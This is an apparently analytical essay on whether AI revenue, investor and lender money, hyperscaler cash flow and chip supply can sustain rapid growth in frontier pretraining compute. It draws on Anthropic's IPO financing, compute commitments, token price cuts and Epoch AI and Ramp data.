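### Do the buyers profit?

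Customers will keep spending more on AI only if it earns or saves them more than it costs, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI and concluded that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Sam Altman called corporate concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far.

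Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months. Its president, Andrew Macdonald, then said it was hard to connect rising spending on Claude with anything customers valued, such as more useful features, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*. Businesses using Ramp had increased their average monthly spending on tokens 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, and some now thought they had moved too fast.

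Anthropic's revenue still grew 47% in the quarter after Bain's survey appeared. Buyers may see benefits the survey missed, or they may be paying for experiments they will later abandon. For at least a year or two, a firm that pays because it fears falling behind looks the same in Anthropic's accounts as one that profits from AI.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States, the difference between what it is worth to users and what they pay for it, is $172 billion a year. Even if AI companies could charge Americans for all of that, they would collect an extra sum of less than a fifth of a trillion dollars a year. Better models and users in other countries would raise the total, but no company can charge each user exactly what the product is worth to them.

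### Better models or wider use?

A trillion dollars a year is far more than current customers spend on AI's current uses, so it matters whether growth comes from better models (progress) or wider use of existing ones (diffusion). You and Bye describe a technology's growth as a stack of S-curves, in which sales start slowly, rise steeply and level off until an improvement starts the next curve. They suggest that the next curves after coding agents could come from AI that handles large projects or automates office work well beyond coding.

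Ramp's records contain a small test of this idea. In November 2025, the share of American businesses that paid for AI was flat at 45%. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* attributed the earlier rise to a jump in what the models could do, and suggested that another rise would need another jump of some kind. Coding agents then improved greatly, and the share rose to 55.9% by September 2026. This fits the argument for progress, though some of the increase may come from changes in measurement. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* says the company had revised its method to capture more large-company spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

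Adoption is slowing again. The share of firms that pay for AI rose by only 0.62 percentage points in September, and Kharazian thinks the market is near the "top of the S-curve" for new customers. If so, growth would have to come from firms that already pay, and the typical one spends so little that it has plenty of room to spend more. If the median firm spent as much as a firm at the bottom of the top 10%, its spending would rise 40- to 50-fold.

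The same data give some reason to doubt that better models will bring this about on their own. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes adoption of Anthropic's expensive Fable 5 as mediocre. The share of usage that went to the most capable models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, according to Fortune. Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026) reports that Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, explains this by comparing models to workers with different IQs. If a job such as accounting needs an IQ of 120, an improvement from 90 to 115 is worth a lot, but one from 120 to 150 is worth very little.

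Glyman's point is strongest for jobs that firms already give to AI. But the argument by You and Bye depends on models that could do jobs no current model can, and a firm's current bills can't show how much it would pay for those.

Agents that work without supervision would probably be the largest new market, because their use would not depend on how much time employees have to instruct them. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens and Kharazian, 2026) looks for such agents in Ramp's records. If agents worked around the clock, a growing share of AI use should fall on weekends. Sunday would have 14.3% of tokens if use were spread evenly over the week, but its share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments.

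This is decent evidence that people still start most of the work. It is weaker evidence about how much work agents do, since an employee can start an agent on a six-hour task on a weekday. An agent that answers customers' requests would also do less on weekends if customers sent fewer requests then. And the Sunday share could have fallen because office firms began using AI alongside the enthusiasts who had been working on weekends.

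### From compute to revenue and back

In the optimistic case, a developer uses more compute to train a better model, customers pay more for it, and the developer spends the extra revenue on more compute. If each round raises revenue enough to pay for the next, the developer could reach a trillion dollars a year even if today's models could not earn that much.

AI Futures, a forecasting group, estimates that revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models into one score. Anthropic's revenue run rate would have to grow about 12-fold to reach a trillion dollars. If the estimate holds, that would require models that score about 16 points higher than today's.

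To keep the loop going, revenue would have to grow 5.1-fold for a tenfold step in training compute over two years. By AI Futures' rule, that growth would take about 11 more points on the index. If the step took four years, revenue would have to grow 2.6-fold, which would take about 6 more points. Better training methods also raise the score, so not all of these points have to come from the extra compute.

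The rule may overestimate how much revenue future gains in the index would bring in. Scores and revenue have both risen over the same few years, but more people were also learning about AI and starting to use it, so some of the sales growth may have come from this diffusion rather than from better models. The value of a point on the index may also change when the tests no longer resemble the work that customers want done.

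The loop could fail in several places. More compute might improve the models less than before, or, as Glyman suspects, the improvement might not matter to most customers. Customers might want the better model but pay little for it because several developers offer something similar. Because developers order compute in advance, one disappointing year could also leave them too little money for the next step.

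Some of the money in the loop comes from investors rather than customers. Freedom Bunker cites the investment firm Coatue, which helped lead funding rounds for both Anthropic and the parent company of Cursor, a coding tool. Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together accounted for about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion run rate in 2025. Coatue's money helps Cursor buy tokens from Anthropic, and those sales make Coatue's shares in Anthropic more valuable. Cursor has real users, so its spending is not simply circular, but a startup can pay for tokens out of its funding only while that funding lasts.

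### Falling prices

Developers cut their prices sharply in 2026. OpenAI launched its small model GPT-5.6 Luna in June at $6 per million output tokens and cut the price by 80% in July, to $1.20 (Woolf 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). In September it halved the prices of the newer GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic reduced prices for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, 20% less than Opus 5 cost at its launch in July. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan 2026) reports that the two companies released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other on 22 September.

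AI companies can still earn more from cheaper tokens if customers use enough of them. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find new uses for cheaper power. Glyman said in November 2026 that this effect, known as the Jevons paradox, had stopped holding for AI over the previous two months.

Businesses using Ramp raised their token spending by 42% in July, then by only 1.5% across August and September. In October they spent 1.65% more than in September while the average price fell by 21%, so their token use must have grown by about 29%, just enough to make up for the lower price. Glyman's claim is a little too strong, because spending did not fall when tokens got cheaper. But some of the growth in use would have happened anyway, so the price cuts probably caused less than the full 29%.

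The result also depends on the dates and customers counted. UA.News reports that token spending on Ramp rose by 8.9% between 23 September and 23 October, and Anthropic's run rate rose by 14% in October. Ramp's customers are all American businesses. Glyman acknowledged that new models might make spending grow again.

Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, its revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. The cuts therefore explain only a small part of the slowdown from 144% growth the quarter before. The September cuts came late in the quarter, so most of their effect would show up afterwards.

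A company can reach a trillion dollars a year while prices fall only if use grows very fast. Ramp found that the effective price of a million tokens had dropped by 41% since March, to $0.68, or roughly 10% a month. Anthropic needs revenue growth of 5.2% a month to reach a trillion-dollar run rate by the end of 2030. If prices kept falling by 10% a month, it would have to sell about 17% more tokens each month, or 6.5 times as many each year. Tokens grew faster than that in October, but Anthropic would need to keep up such growth for four years.

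### Cheap models that anyone can run

Open-weight models put more pressure on prices. Their developers publish the parameters, so customers can run a model on their own machines or choose among companies that run it for them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of such models, charges as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Opus 5.5, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). Woolf points out that OpenAI's own chart for the 80% cut suggests that, without the cut, Luna would have been worse value than a DeepSeek model.

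Before the price war, Kharazian was less concerned. In *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, he took the absence of broad price cuts as consistent with American developers losing little business to cheaper models. By the same reasoning, the cuts since then suggest they are losing more, although competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could also explain the cuts.

Chinese models received about 48% of requests in early October on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers choose among models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%. But requests are a poor measure of revenue, since Dong-A Ilbo's figures for OpenAI and Google leave less than 4% of requests for Anthropic, which was earning more than OpenAI at the time. OpenRouter's customers are also the ones most likely to switch between models.

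Open-weight models can still take valuable customers. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so it can now serve some users without paying Anthropic. The American company Fireworks runs Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 on machines in the United States and keeps no customer data, which removes one common objection to Chinese models.

The Truthdig article *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* argues that cheap models make a trillion dollars of revenue almost impossible, because hardly anyone needs the most capable models, and OpenAI and Anthropic can't earn that much from small models priced at 50 cents per million output tokens (enough for about 75 papers of 20 pages each). But if hardly anyone needed the most capable models, they would not still account for 45% of usage on Ramp. The article also claims that the two companies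 need more than a trillion dollars in revenue to be profitable, but Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026.

The argument about cheap tokens is better. At 50 cents per million tokens, a trillion dollars a year buys 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens, or about 55 million a day for each of 100 million workers. Nobody could read that much, so software would have to use nearly all of it. In a biology project Anthropic described in September, about 950 agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours, or about 250,000 a day each. At that rate, spending a trillion dollars would take around 220 agents per worker, running day and night. At $20 per million, the price of output tokens from Opus 5.5, it would take five or six. A trillion dollars a year is much easier to imagine if customers keep paying high prices for the best models, or if agents spread far beyond what Ramp can see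 today.

Competition also affects how much training a trillion dollars of revenue can pay for. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 88% in early 2025. If prices halved and customers used twice as many tokens, revenue would stay the same, but serving costs would double to about 30% of it unless each token also became cheaper to produce. The share left for training, research and internal use would drop from 36% to about 21%, a loss of $150 billion a year on a trillion dollars of revenue. Tokens have been getting cheaper to produce, so competition would shrink the training budget only if prices fell faster than those costs.

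## Could investors, lenders or parent companies pay instead?

A developer can buy compute long before its customers have paid for it. According to josiahwaters in *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's business brought in $6.57 billion of cash over the first nine months of 2026, while investors and lenders provided $110.74 billion. If outside money could keep growing, pretraining could keep growing without a trillion dollars a year of revenue.

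### Selling shares

An AI developer never has to repay the money it raises by selling shares. If revenue falls short, the shareholders bear the loss, and the developer keeps whatever it has built.

Anthropic's share sale closed on 20 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that the public paid $93.5 billion. The company received about $91.6 billion of that, and existing shareholders received the rest. Seven suppliers (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price. SpaceX had set the previous record for a first public sale, $75 billion, in June, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic beat that record even though the Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October.

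The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) put Anthropic's cash at about $230 billion, before the underwriters bought $12 billion of optional extra shares. The total, roughly $240 billion, would pay for about 5 gigawatts at $45 billion per gigawatt. But the share sale raised only about a quarter of the $459 billion that a tenfold step from 2 gigawatts would cost over two years.

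Anthropic sold roughly 8% of the company at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Raising $459 billion at the same price would mean selling more than 30%, and investors might not pay that price for so many shares. About half of the institutions that applied for shares got none, so Anthropic could probably have sold more. But it has indicated that this was probably its last share sale for the foreseeable future, partly because a public company can borrow more easily. Share prices also depend on the revenue that investors expect, so a developer with disappointing sales would find it harder to raise money this way just when it needed the money.

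### Leases, loans and cloud contracts

Anthropic's own capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Other companies buy most of the machines and charge Anthropic for using them.

UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes one such deal, worth $63 billion. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company, which buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount still outstanding, Broadcom covers the difference.

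Suppose that happens with $50 billion outstanding, and the equipment sells for $20 billion. Broadcom pays $16.25 billion to bring the lenders' recovery up to $36.25 billion, which is 72.5% of the debt, and the lenders lose the remaining $13.75 billion. Broadcom's largest possible loss is about $43 billion. The sale price could well be low, because Google's TPUs, which Broadcom produces, suit fewer customers than Nvidia's chips. Anthropic would also be most likely to default when other AI companies were short of money and selling chips too.

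Broadcom may also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay for its leases. Anthropic would cover its rent with notes, which are promises to pay later, and the 9% interest would compound instead of being paid in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price. Over five years, $42 billion would grow to about $65 billion at 9% and $77 billion at 13%. Weak sales could therefore hurt Anthropic's existing shareholders by increasing its debt and by giving Broadcom new shares at a discount. Broadcom would lose money if Anthropic could not repay and its shares were worth little.

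Anthropic's cloud contracts commit it to paying Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses what it ordered (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It pays only as they deliver. If revenue is lower than expected, Anthropic's shareholders lose first, because the company must still pay for idle chips. The cloud companies lose if Anthropic can't pay.

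SpaceX bears more of the risk in its contract with Anthropic, because Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could also leave on the same terms under the original deal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), so Anthropic can't fully rely on the capacity.

Several suppliers are also shareholders. A chip maker that buys $1 billion of a developer's shares and then receives $1 billion of orders has in effect swapped chips for shares. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so some of it may not arrive if sales are weak. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warns that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system.

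### How much has Anthropic promised to pay?

Reports in the autumn of 2026 gave very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments, because they counted different things at different dates.

| Total ($ billion) | What it counts | How much is firm |
|---|---|---|
| 518 | Planned spending over a decade, from an early confidential prospectus | About 80% |
| 542–567 | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of reserved chips | Not given |
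| 630 | Seven contracts for cloud capacity and equipment | 70% |
| About 800 | Outside estimates that add up separate deals | Not given |
| 901 | All purchase commitments and leases up to 2045 | About 76% |

IBTimes UK traces the lowest total to a Reuters report from September. The second comes from UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, and the third from Tully. Tom's Hardware and MarketWatch each put the total at about $800 billion, but MarketWatch's figure includes spending that may never happen. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) attributes the last total, $900.9 billion, to Anthropic's filing of 10 November.

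Leases account for much of the difference. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $475 billion for cloud contracts alone and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Anthropic also kept signing deals, and its agreement with SpaceX grew from nearly $45 billion in May to as much as $120.5 billion in October.

The firm share of the last total comes from a version of the filing from eight days earlier, when the total was $895.4 billion. Of that, $213.8 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, and the remaining $681.6 billion was firm, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The SpaceX contract probably makes up over half of the conditional part. Neither version includes the $125–150 billion of reserved chips that Google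 is due to supply between 2028 and 2031. Adding them would bring the total to just over a trillion dollars.

Anthropic has enough cash to meet these bills for a while. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If the later payments are spread evenly, $240 billion would cover them all until early 2029, even if every customer left. That doesn't include salaries. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. The cash makes a sudden collapse unlikely, but most of it will go on capacity that Anthropic has already ordered.

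### OpenAI's growing cash shortfall

OpenAI's planned compute spending through 2030 rose from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July. Some of that rise may come from a change of definition, since the July figure, as Stan points out, covers "infrastructure" as well as computing power.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* breaks down the cash shortfall OpenAI expects over the five years. Compute alone would cost slightly more than its projected $840 billion of revenue, and everything else would cost another $262 billion.

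OpenAI's earlier forecasts were much rosier. The first three totals below add up yearly figures from The Decoder, some of them approximate.

| When OpenAI made the forecast | Total free cash flow, 2026–2030 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | +14 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | −69 |
| First quarter of 2026 | −179 |
| May 2026 | −305 |
| July 2026 | −278 |

Investors put $122 billion into OpenAI in March 2026, even though its forecast cash burn had grown by nearly $200 billion in a year. OpenAI is on track to use up that money by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. Raising the other $156 billion from investors would mean selling about 13% of the company at the $1.2 trillion valuation it has discussed with them. That seems feasible if they still expect $350 billion of revenue in 2030. Altman has ruled out a public share sale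 in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety, so for now the money must come from private investors or lenders.

The shortfall also understates how much OpenAI depends on outside money, because partners finance many of its data centres and their spending doesn't appear in OpenAI's cash flow. If OpenAI's revenue falls short, those partners and their lenders could lose money too.

### What the hyperscalers can afford

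Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The next table compares their third-quarter capital spending with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses brought in before that spending.

| $ billion | Capital spending plan for 2026 | Third-quarter capital spending | Operating cash flow | Spending as a share of cash flow |
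|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 75.8 | 42.3 | 179% |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | 51.4 | 42.3 | 121% |
| Meta | 135–145 | 34.9 | 32.8 | 106% |
| Microsoft | 170 | 39.4 | 58.0 | 68% |
| All four | 720–740 | 201.5 | 175.4 | 115% |

Most of the quarterly figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. Amazon's capital spending comes from Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Microsoft's $39.4 billion in cash spending comes from an analyst quoted in Mediafax's *„Cash is king” în cursa AI*. With leases, the total was $45.2 billion. For every company except Meta, operating cash flow is capital spending plus free cash flow.

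A single quarter may not be typical. Amazon's spending was about 125% of its operating cash flow over the twelve months to September, and a $5.2 billion European Union fine reduced Alphabet's cash flow. Still, three of the four companies spent more than they brought in, and Amazon and Alphabet both plan to increase spending significantly in 2027, though neither has said by how much.

Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That implies they would have operating cash flow of about a trillion dollars and spend 116% of it, about the same share as in the third quarter. If the estimate covers the same four companies, their spending would grow about 1.6-fold in 2027, slower than the 2.35-fold a year in Nesov's calculation for training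 systems. The rating agency S&P expects six large companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029.

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have been filling the gap with outside money. They issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta $95 billion. Meta's advertising business is profitable, but the company is still getting some money from its chip supplier, Nvidia, which agreed to put $3 billion into Meta's sale.

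Investors are becoming less willing to fund growing budgets. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results, while Oracle's shares rose by nearly 11% when it announced that it would limit outside financing. Musk said that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue beyond AI data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*. That is an exaggeration, since Anthropic had just arranged $63 billion of leases, though it needed Broadcom's guarantee to do so.

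### Could Google or Meta buy a $700 billion system?

Two years later, a system ten times as fast as Nesov's $140 billion one would cost about $714 billion. Spread over the system's life, with power and financing included, the cost would be $157–214 billion a year. At the third-quarter rate, operating cash flow is about $170 billion a year at Alphabet and $130 billion at Meta, and both companies already spend all of it. The $714 billion alone equals just over four years of Alphabet's operating cash flow, or more than five years of Meta's.

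So neither company could pay for such a system from its present business without giving up nearly everything else it builds. But a tenfold increase over four years, starting from 2 gigawatts, would cost about $234 billion to build and, at Nesov's lower yearly rate, $51 billion a year to own and run, which is about 30% of Alphabet's cash flow and 39% of Meta's. Either company could therefore keep its pretraining growing at a slower rate, about 1.8-fold a year, for several years without a trillion dollars of AI revenue, if its managers wanted to and its shareholders let them.

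But Google's other businesses also depend on AI. Its cloud revenue grew 103% in a year, to $30.7 billion for the quarter, and Anthropic alone has promised to pay it $121.3 billion by 2033. Google's search revenue grew 12%, less than the 14.7% analysts expected, and managers admit that AI answers don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. If AI developers ran short of money, Google would lose some of the income it could spend on its own models. Meta would lose less, because its advertisers pay for AI only indirectly, through better-targeted adverts.

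Pooling money would increase compute once, after which growth would return to its previous pace. The four hyperscalers' combined capital spending for 2026 would just about buy the $714 billion system, but their cloud customers would get no new capacity that year. If four developers with equal budgets trained one model together, they would have four times the compute each could buy alone, which is about the gain from four years of ordinary progress in chips. They would also have to share a product they now compete to sell, and competition authorities might object. Rivals already share machines, as Anthropic does when it rents from Google and SpaceX, but each trains its own models. Developers seem more likely to pool their budgets by merging after a funding crisis than by cooperating during a boom.

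A large government could afford the system more easily. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so $157–214 billion would be 2–3% of its budget, and a government wouldn't need sales to justify the cost. But none of the financing described above relies on a government to pay for training, and voters would want a reason to spend so much on one model. A government would probably fund training on this scale only if it came to see the largest training run as a military necessity.

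### Why outside money must keep growing

Investors and lenders can make one training system much larger, but training compute keeps growing at the old pace only if they contribute more each year. Anthropic's financing for 2026 comes to about $228 billion, counting the first nine months and the November share sale. If Anthropic raised that much every year and spent it all on compute, its compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year. For its budget to grow 2.35-fold a year, it would have to raise about $540 billion in 2027 and $1.26 trillion in 2028, and the 2028 amount is most of what the company was worth when it listed.

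Loans let a developer buy a larger system sooner by committing later revenue. Say a developer can spare $40 billion a year for training. It could save for four years and buy a $160 billion system, or borrow almost the whole price now and repay it over five years at 8.5% interest. Borrowing gets it the system four years sooner, but the $40 billion a year then goes to repaying the loan. Unless its revenue grows, it can't afford a larger system during those five years without finding another lender.

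If outside money doubles the training budget, each step arrives earlier by roughly the time revenue takes to double. That is about 14 months at the 1.8-fold annual growth OpenAI expects, and about three years at 25% a year. Slower growth makes the loan more useful to the developer but riskier for the lender, who has to wait longer for the revenue. Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic to have no free cash flow until 2030, so any new loans before then would have to rely on revenue in the 2030s.

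Outside money could therefore plausibly pay for the next step before revenue catches up. It could pay for a second step only if lenders had seen enough revenue from the first, or if a much richer company took over the funding.

### What a funding collapse would leave behind

Nesov expects that a slowdown around 2029 or 2030 would leave many AI developers and cloud companies bankrupt or irrelevant, with Google as a possible exception. If the largest surviving developer had to halve its budget, it would need two years of chip improvements just to regain its earlier level of training compute.

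Equipment can stay in use after its owner goes bankrupt. Global Crossing and Level 3, two companies from his dot-com comparison, both built huge fibre-optic networks around 2000. Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, but its cables kept carrying traffic, and Level 3 bought the company in 2011.

AI data centres would leave less of lasting value than fibre networks, because fibre can stay useful for decades and chips last about five years. Buildings, power and cooling make up a bit over a quarter of the cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity. If a surviving developer got empty buildings with power and cooling for free, the same budget would buy about a third more compute. That gain equals a little under a year of ordinary progress, or less if newer racks don't fit the old sites.

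For the first few years, though, the idle chips would still work. An owner with no customers should accept any rent that more than covers power and upkeep, perhaps $2 billion a year for a gigawatt of chips that normally rents for about $10 billion. A solvent developer could then rent up to five times as many chips for the same money. Some of the largest training runs might come just after a crash, before the chips wore out, even though few companies would be ordering new ones.

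The comparison also suggests roughly how budgets might grow over several decades. Amazon's $220 billion plan for 2026 is 8 to 12 times the cost of the largest dot-com projects, well above the three or four times that Nesov calculated for a hyperscaler in 2025. If this boom peaks around 2026, the largest budgets will have grown by about 9–10% a year between the dot-com peak and this one. Growth at that rate, combined with better chips, would let pretraining grow about 1.55-fold a year on average, with several bad years after each peak.

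## Could chips, power and construction keep up?

A developer with enough money still needs chips, and buildings and electricity to run them. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the two companies used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

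His world total is uncertain because new chips take time to install. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) later put OpenAI at 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic at 1.19 million, together 18% of the larger total or 24% of the smaller one. Adding Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI brings the sum to 6.1 million, or 38–51%. The rest are used to select adverts and videos, run open-weight models and serve smaller developers.

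### Taking a larger share

Josh You gives an example in which the two leading companies start with 20% of the world's compute. They quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total triples, as it did in 2025. Their share then grows by a third each year.

| End of year | World compute (2025 = 100) | Two leaders' compute | Share of the total | Share of the compute added that year |
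|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 | 20 | 20% | – |
| 2026 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 30% |
| 2027 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 40% |
| 2028 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 53% |
| 2029 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 71% |
| 2030 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 95% |

In 2031 they would need more than the world's entire supply of new chips. Google, Meta and others would be competing for the same chips, so the shortage would come sooner.

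The first two years of the example match an independent estimate. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks the two companies are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40–50% in 2027 (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, August). He doubts they could get 70–80% in 2028. Five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and some of them want that compute for their own models.

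The leaders would also have to outbid everyone else. Patel puts the usual price of compute at $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt and thinks they might have to pay $25–50 billion to get that much of it. A chip shortage would then raise the price of each unit of training. This already happened on a small scale in early 2026, when the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30%, enough to cancel about nine months of ordinary progress in price-performance.

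### What fourfold growth would cost

Once the leading AI companies use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Josh You calculates that sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require AI capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling is the low end, since spending would have to grow 2.9-fold a year if price-performance improved 1.4-fold.

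| | Spending doubles each year | Spending grows 2.9-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion (0.9% of world output) | $1 trillion (0.9%) |
| 2028 | $2 trillion (1.8%) | $2.9 trillion (2.6%) |
| 2029 | $4 trillion (3.6%) | $8 trillion (7%) |
| 2030 | $8 trillion (7%) | $23 trillion (21%) |

The percentages use today's world output of about $110 trillion, so ordinary economic growth would lower the later ones slightly. Josh You concludes that such spending is feasible only if AI makes the whole economy grow dramatically faster. His conclusion seems right even for the first column, because hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

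He adds that there is no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. Suppose the world's compute has tripled in the past year, so two thirds of it is less than a year old, and spending then stays flat. Because chips improve, the same money adds 1.4 times as much compute each year as it did the year before. Ignoring chips that wear out, total compute grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, and its growth gradually slows toward 1.4-fold a year.

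This cushion helps most with experiments and serving customers, which can use chips of any age. If a developer pretrains only on its newest chips, its pretraining growth would drop to 1.4-fold much sooner, as in Nesov's calculation.

### Counting chips instead of dollars

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* proposed calculating training compute from the supply of chips:

training compute = speed per unit of chip area × total area of AI chips made × share of them used in one run × length of the run

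The commenter put the growth of the first three terms at 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5 times a year until about 2028. Their product is about 3.3, close to Nesov's 3.55-fold growth in the speed of training systems.

Two of these sources of growth are temporary. One run can't use more than all the world's chips, so the share it uses must eventually stop rising. AI chip production has also grown quickly by taking over factory space previously used for phone and computer chips. The commenter therefore expected chip production to grow 1.3-fold a year in the long run and chip speed 1.2-fold, for a combined 1.56-fold. At that rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years instead of 22 or 23, and the slowdown would be 2.8-fold instead of 3.7-fold.

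The milder slowdown assumes that the world buys 30% more chip area every year. According to one estimate in the same thread, a dollar might buy about 10% more chip area each year, mostly because Nvidia's margins would shrink. Total spending would then still have to rise by about 18% a year, which a large, healthy industry might manage. The formula's 1.56-fold annual growth in pretraining therefore depends on AI spending continuing to rise.

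Nesov objected that newer wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, are getting harder to make, so chip area probably won't get cheaper. He also saw no reason for world supply to determine one company's budget, unless that company's market share became extreme. The second objection was good in 2025 but is weaker now that two companies take nearly a third of new compute, although a single training system still uses a small part of that compute.

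The 1.2-fold figure for chip speed may be a little high. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, plans to start mass production with its A14 process in 2028. Compared with the 2-nanometre process it introduced in late 2025, A14 should fit almost 20% more circuitry into the same area and run 10–15% faster at the same power, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Even with both gains in full, a chip's speed per unit of area would rise only about 1.12-fold a year. Better chip designs and less precise arithmetic would have to make up the difference to reach 1.2-fold.

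### How long new factories take

AI can't take over much more of the existing chip factory capacity. In a March 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said that Nvidia had become the largest customer of TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. Further growth therefore has to come mostly from new factories, which take longer to build than data centres.

| What has to be built | Epoch AI's estimate (years) | Other evidence |
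|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 1–2 | Amazon has done it in eight months, and xAI in 122 days |
| Very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 | Meta's Hyperion was expected to take 4–5 years in full |
| Upgrade of an existing chip factory | 2 | The machines alone take 12–18 months to arrive |
| New advanced chip factory | 4–5, with permits and preparation | Construction alone takes 2–3 years |

Epoch AI argues that longer waits slow growth because investors prefer to pay for one tenfold increase at a time and see what it earns before deciding on the next. If each result takes a year longer to arrive, each following increase is delayed by a year too. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be half as large as it estimates.

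Developers have since become less patient than this argument assumes. In April, Anthropic (2026) signed for several gigawatts of Google's chips, for delivery from 2027, long before it could know what its previous orders would earn. AMD, which competes with Nvidia, now plans supply with its partners three to five years ahead, up from one or two, according to the investor newsletter Money Morning's *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* (2026). Buyers who order early spend less time waiting for chips once they need them, but they owe more if sales disappoint.

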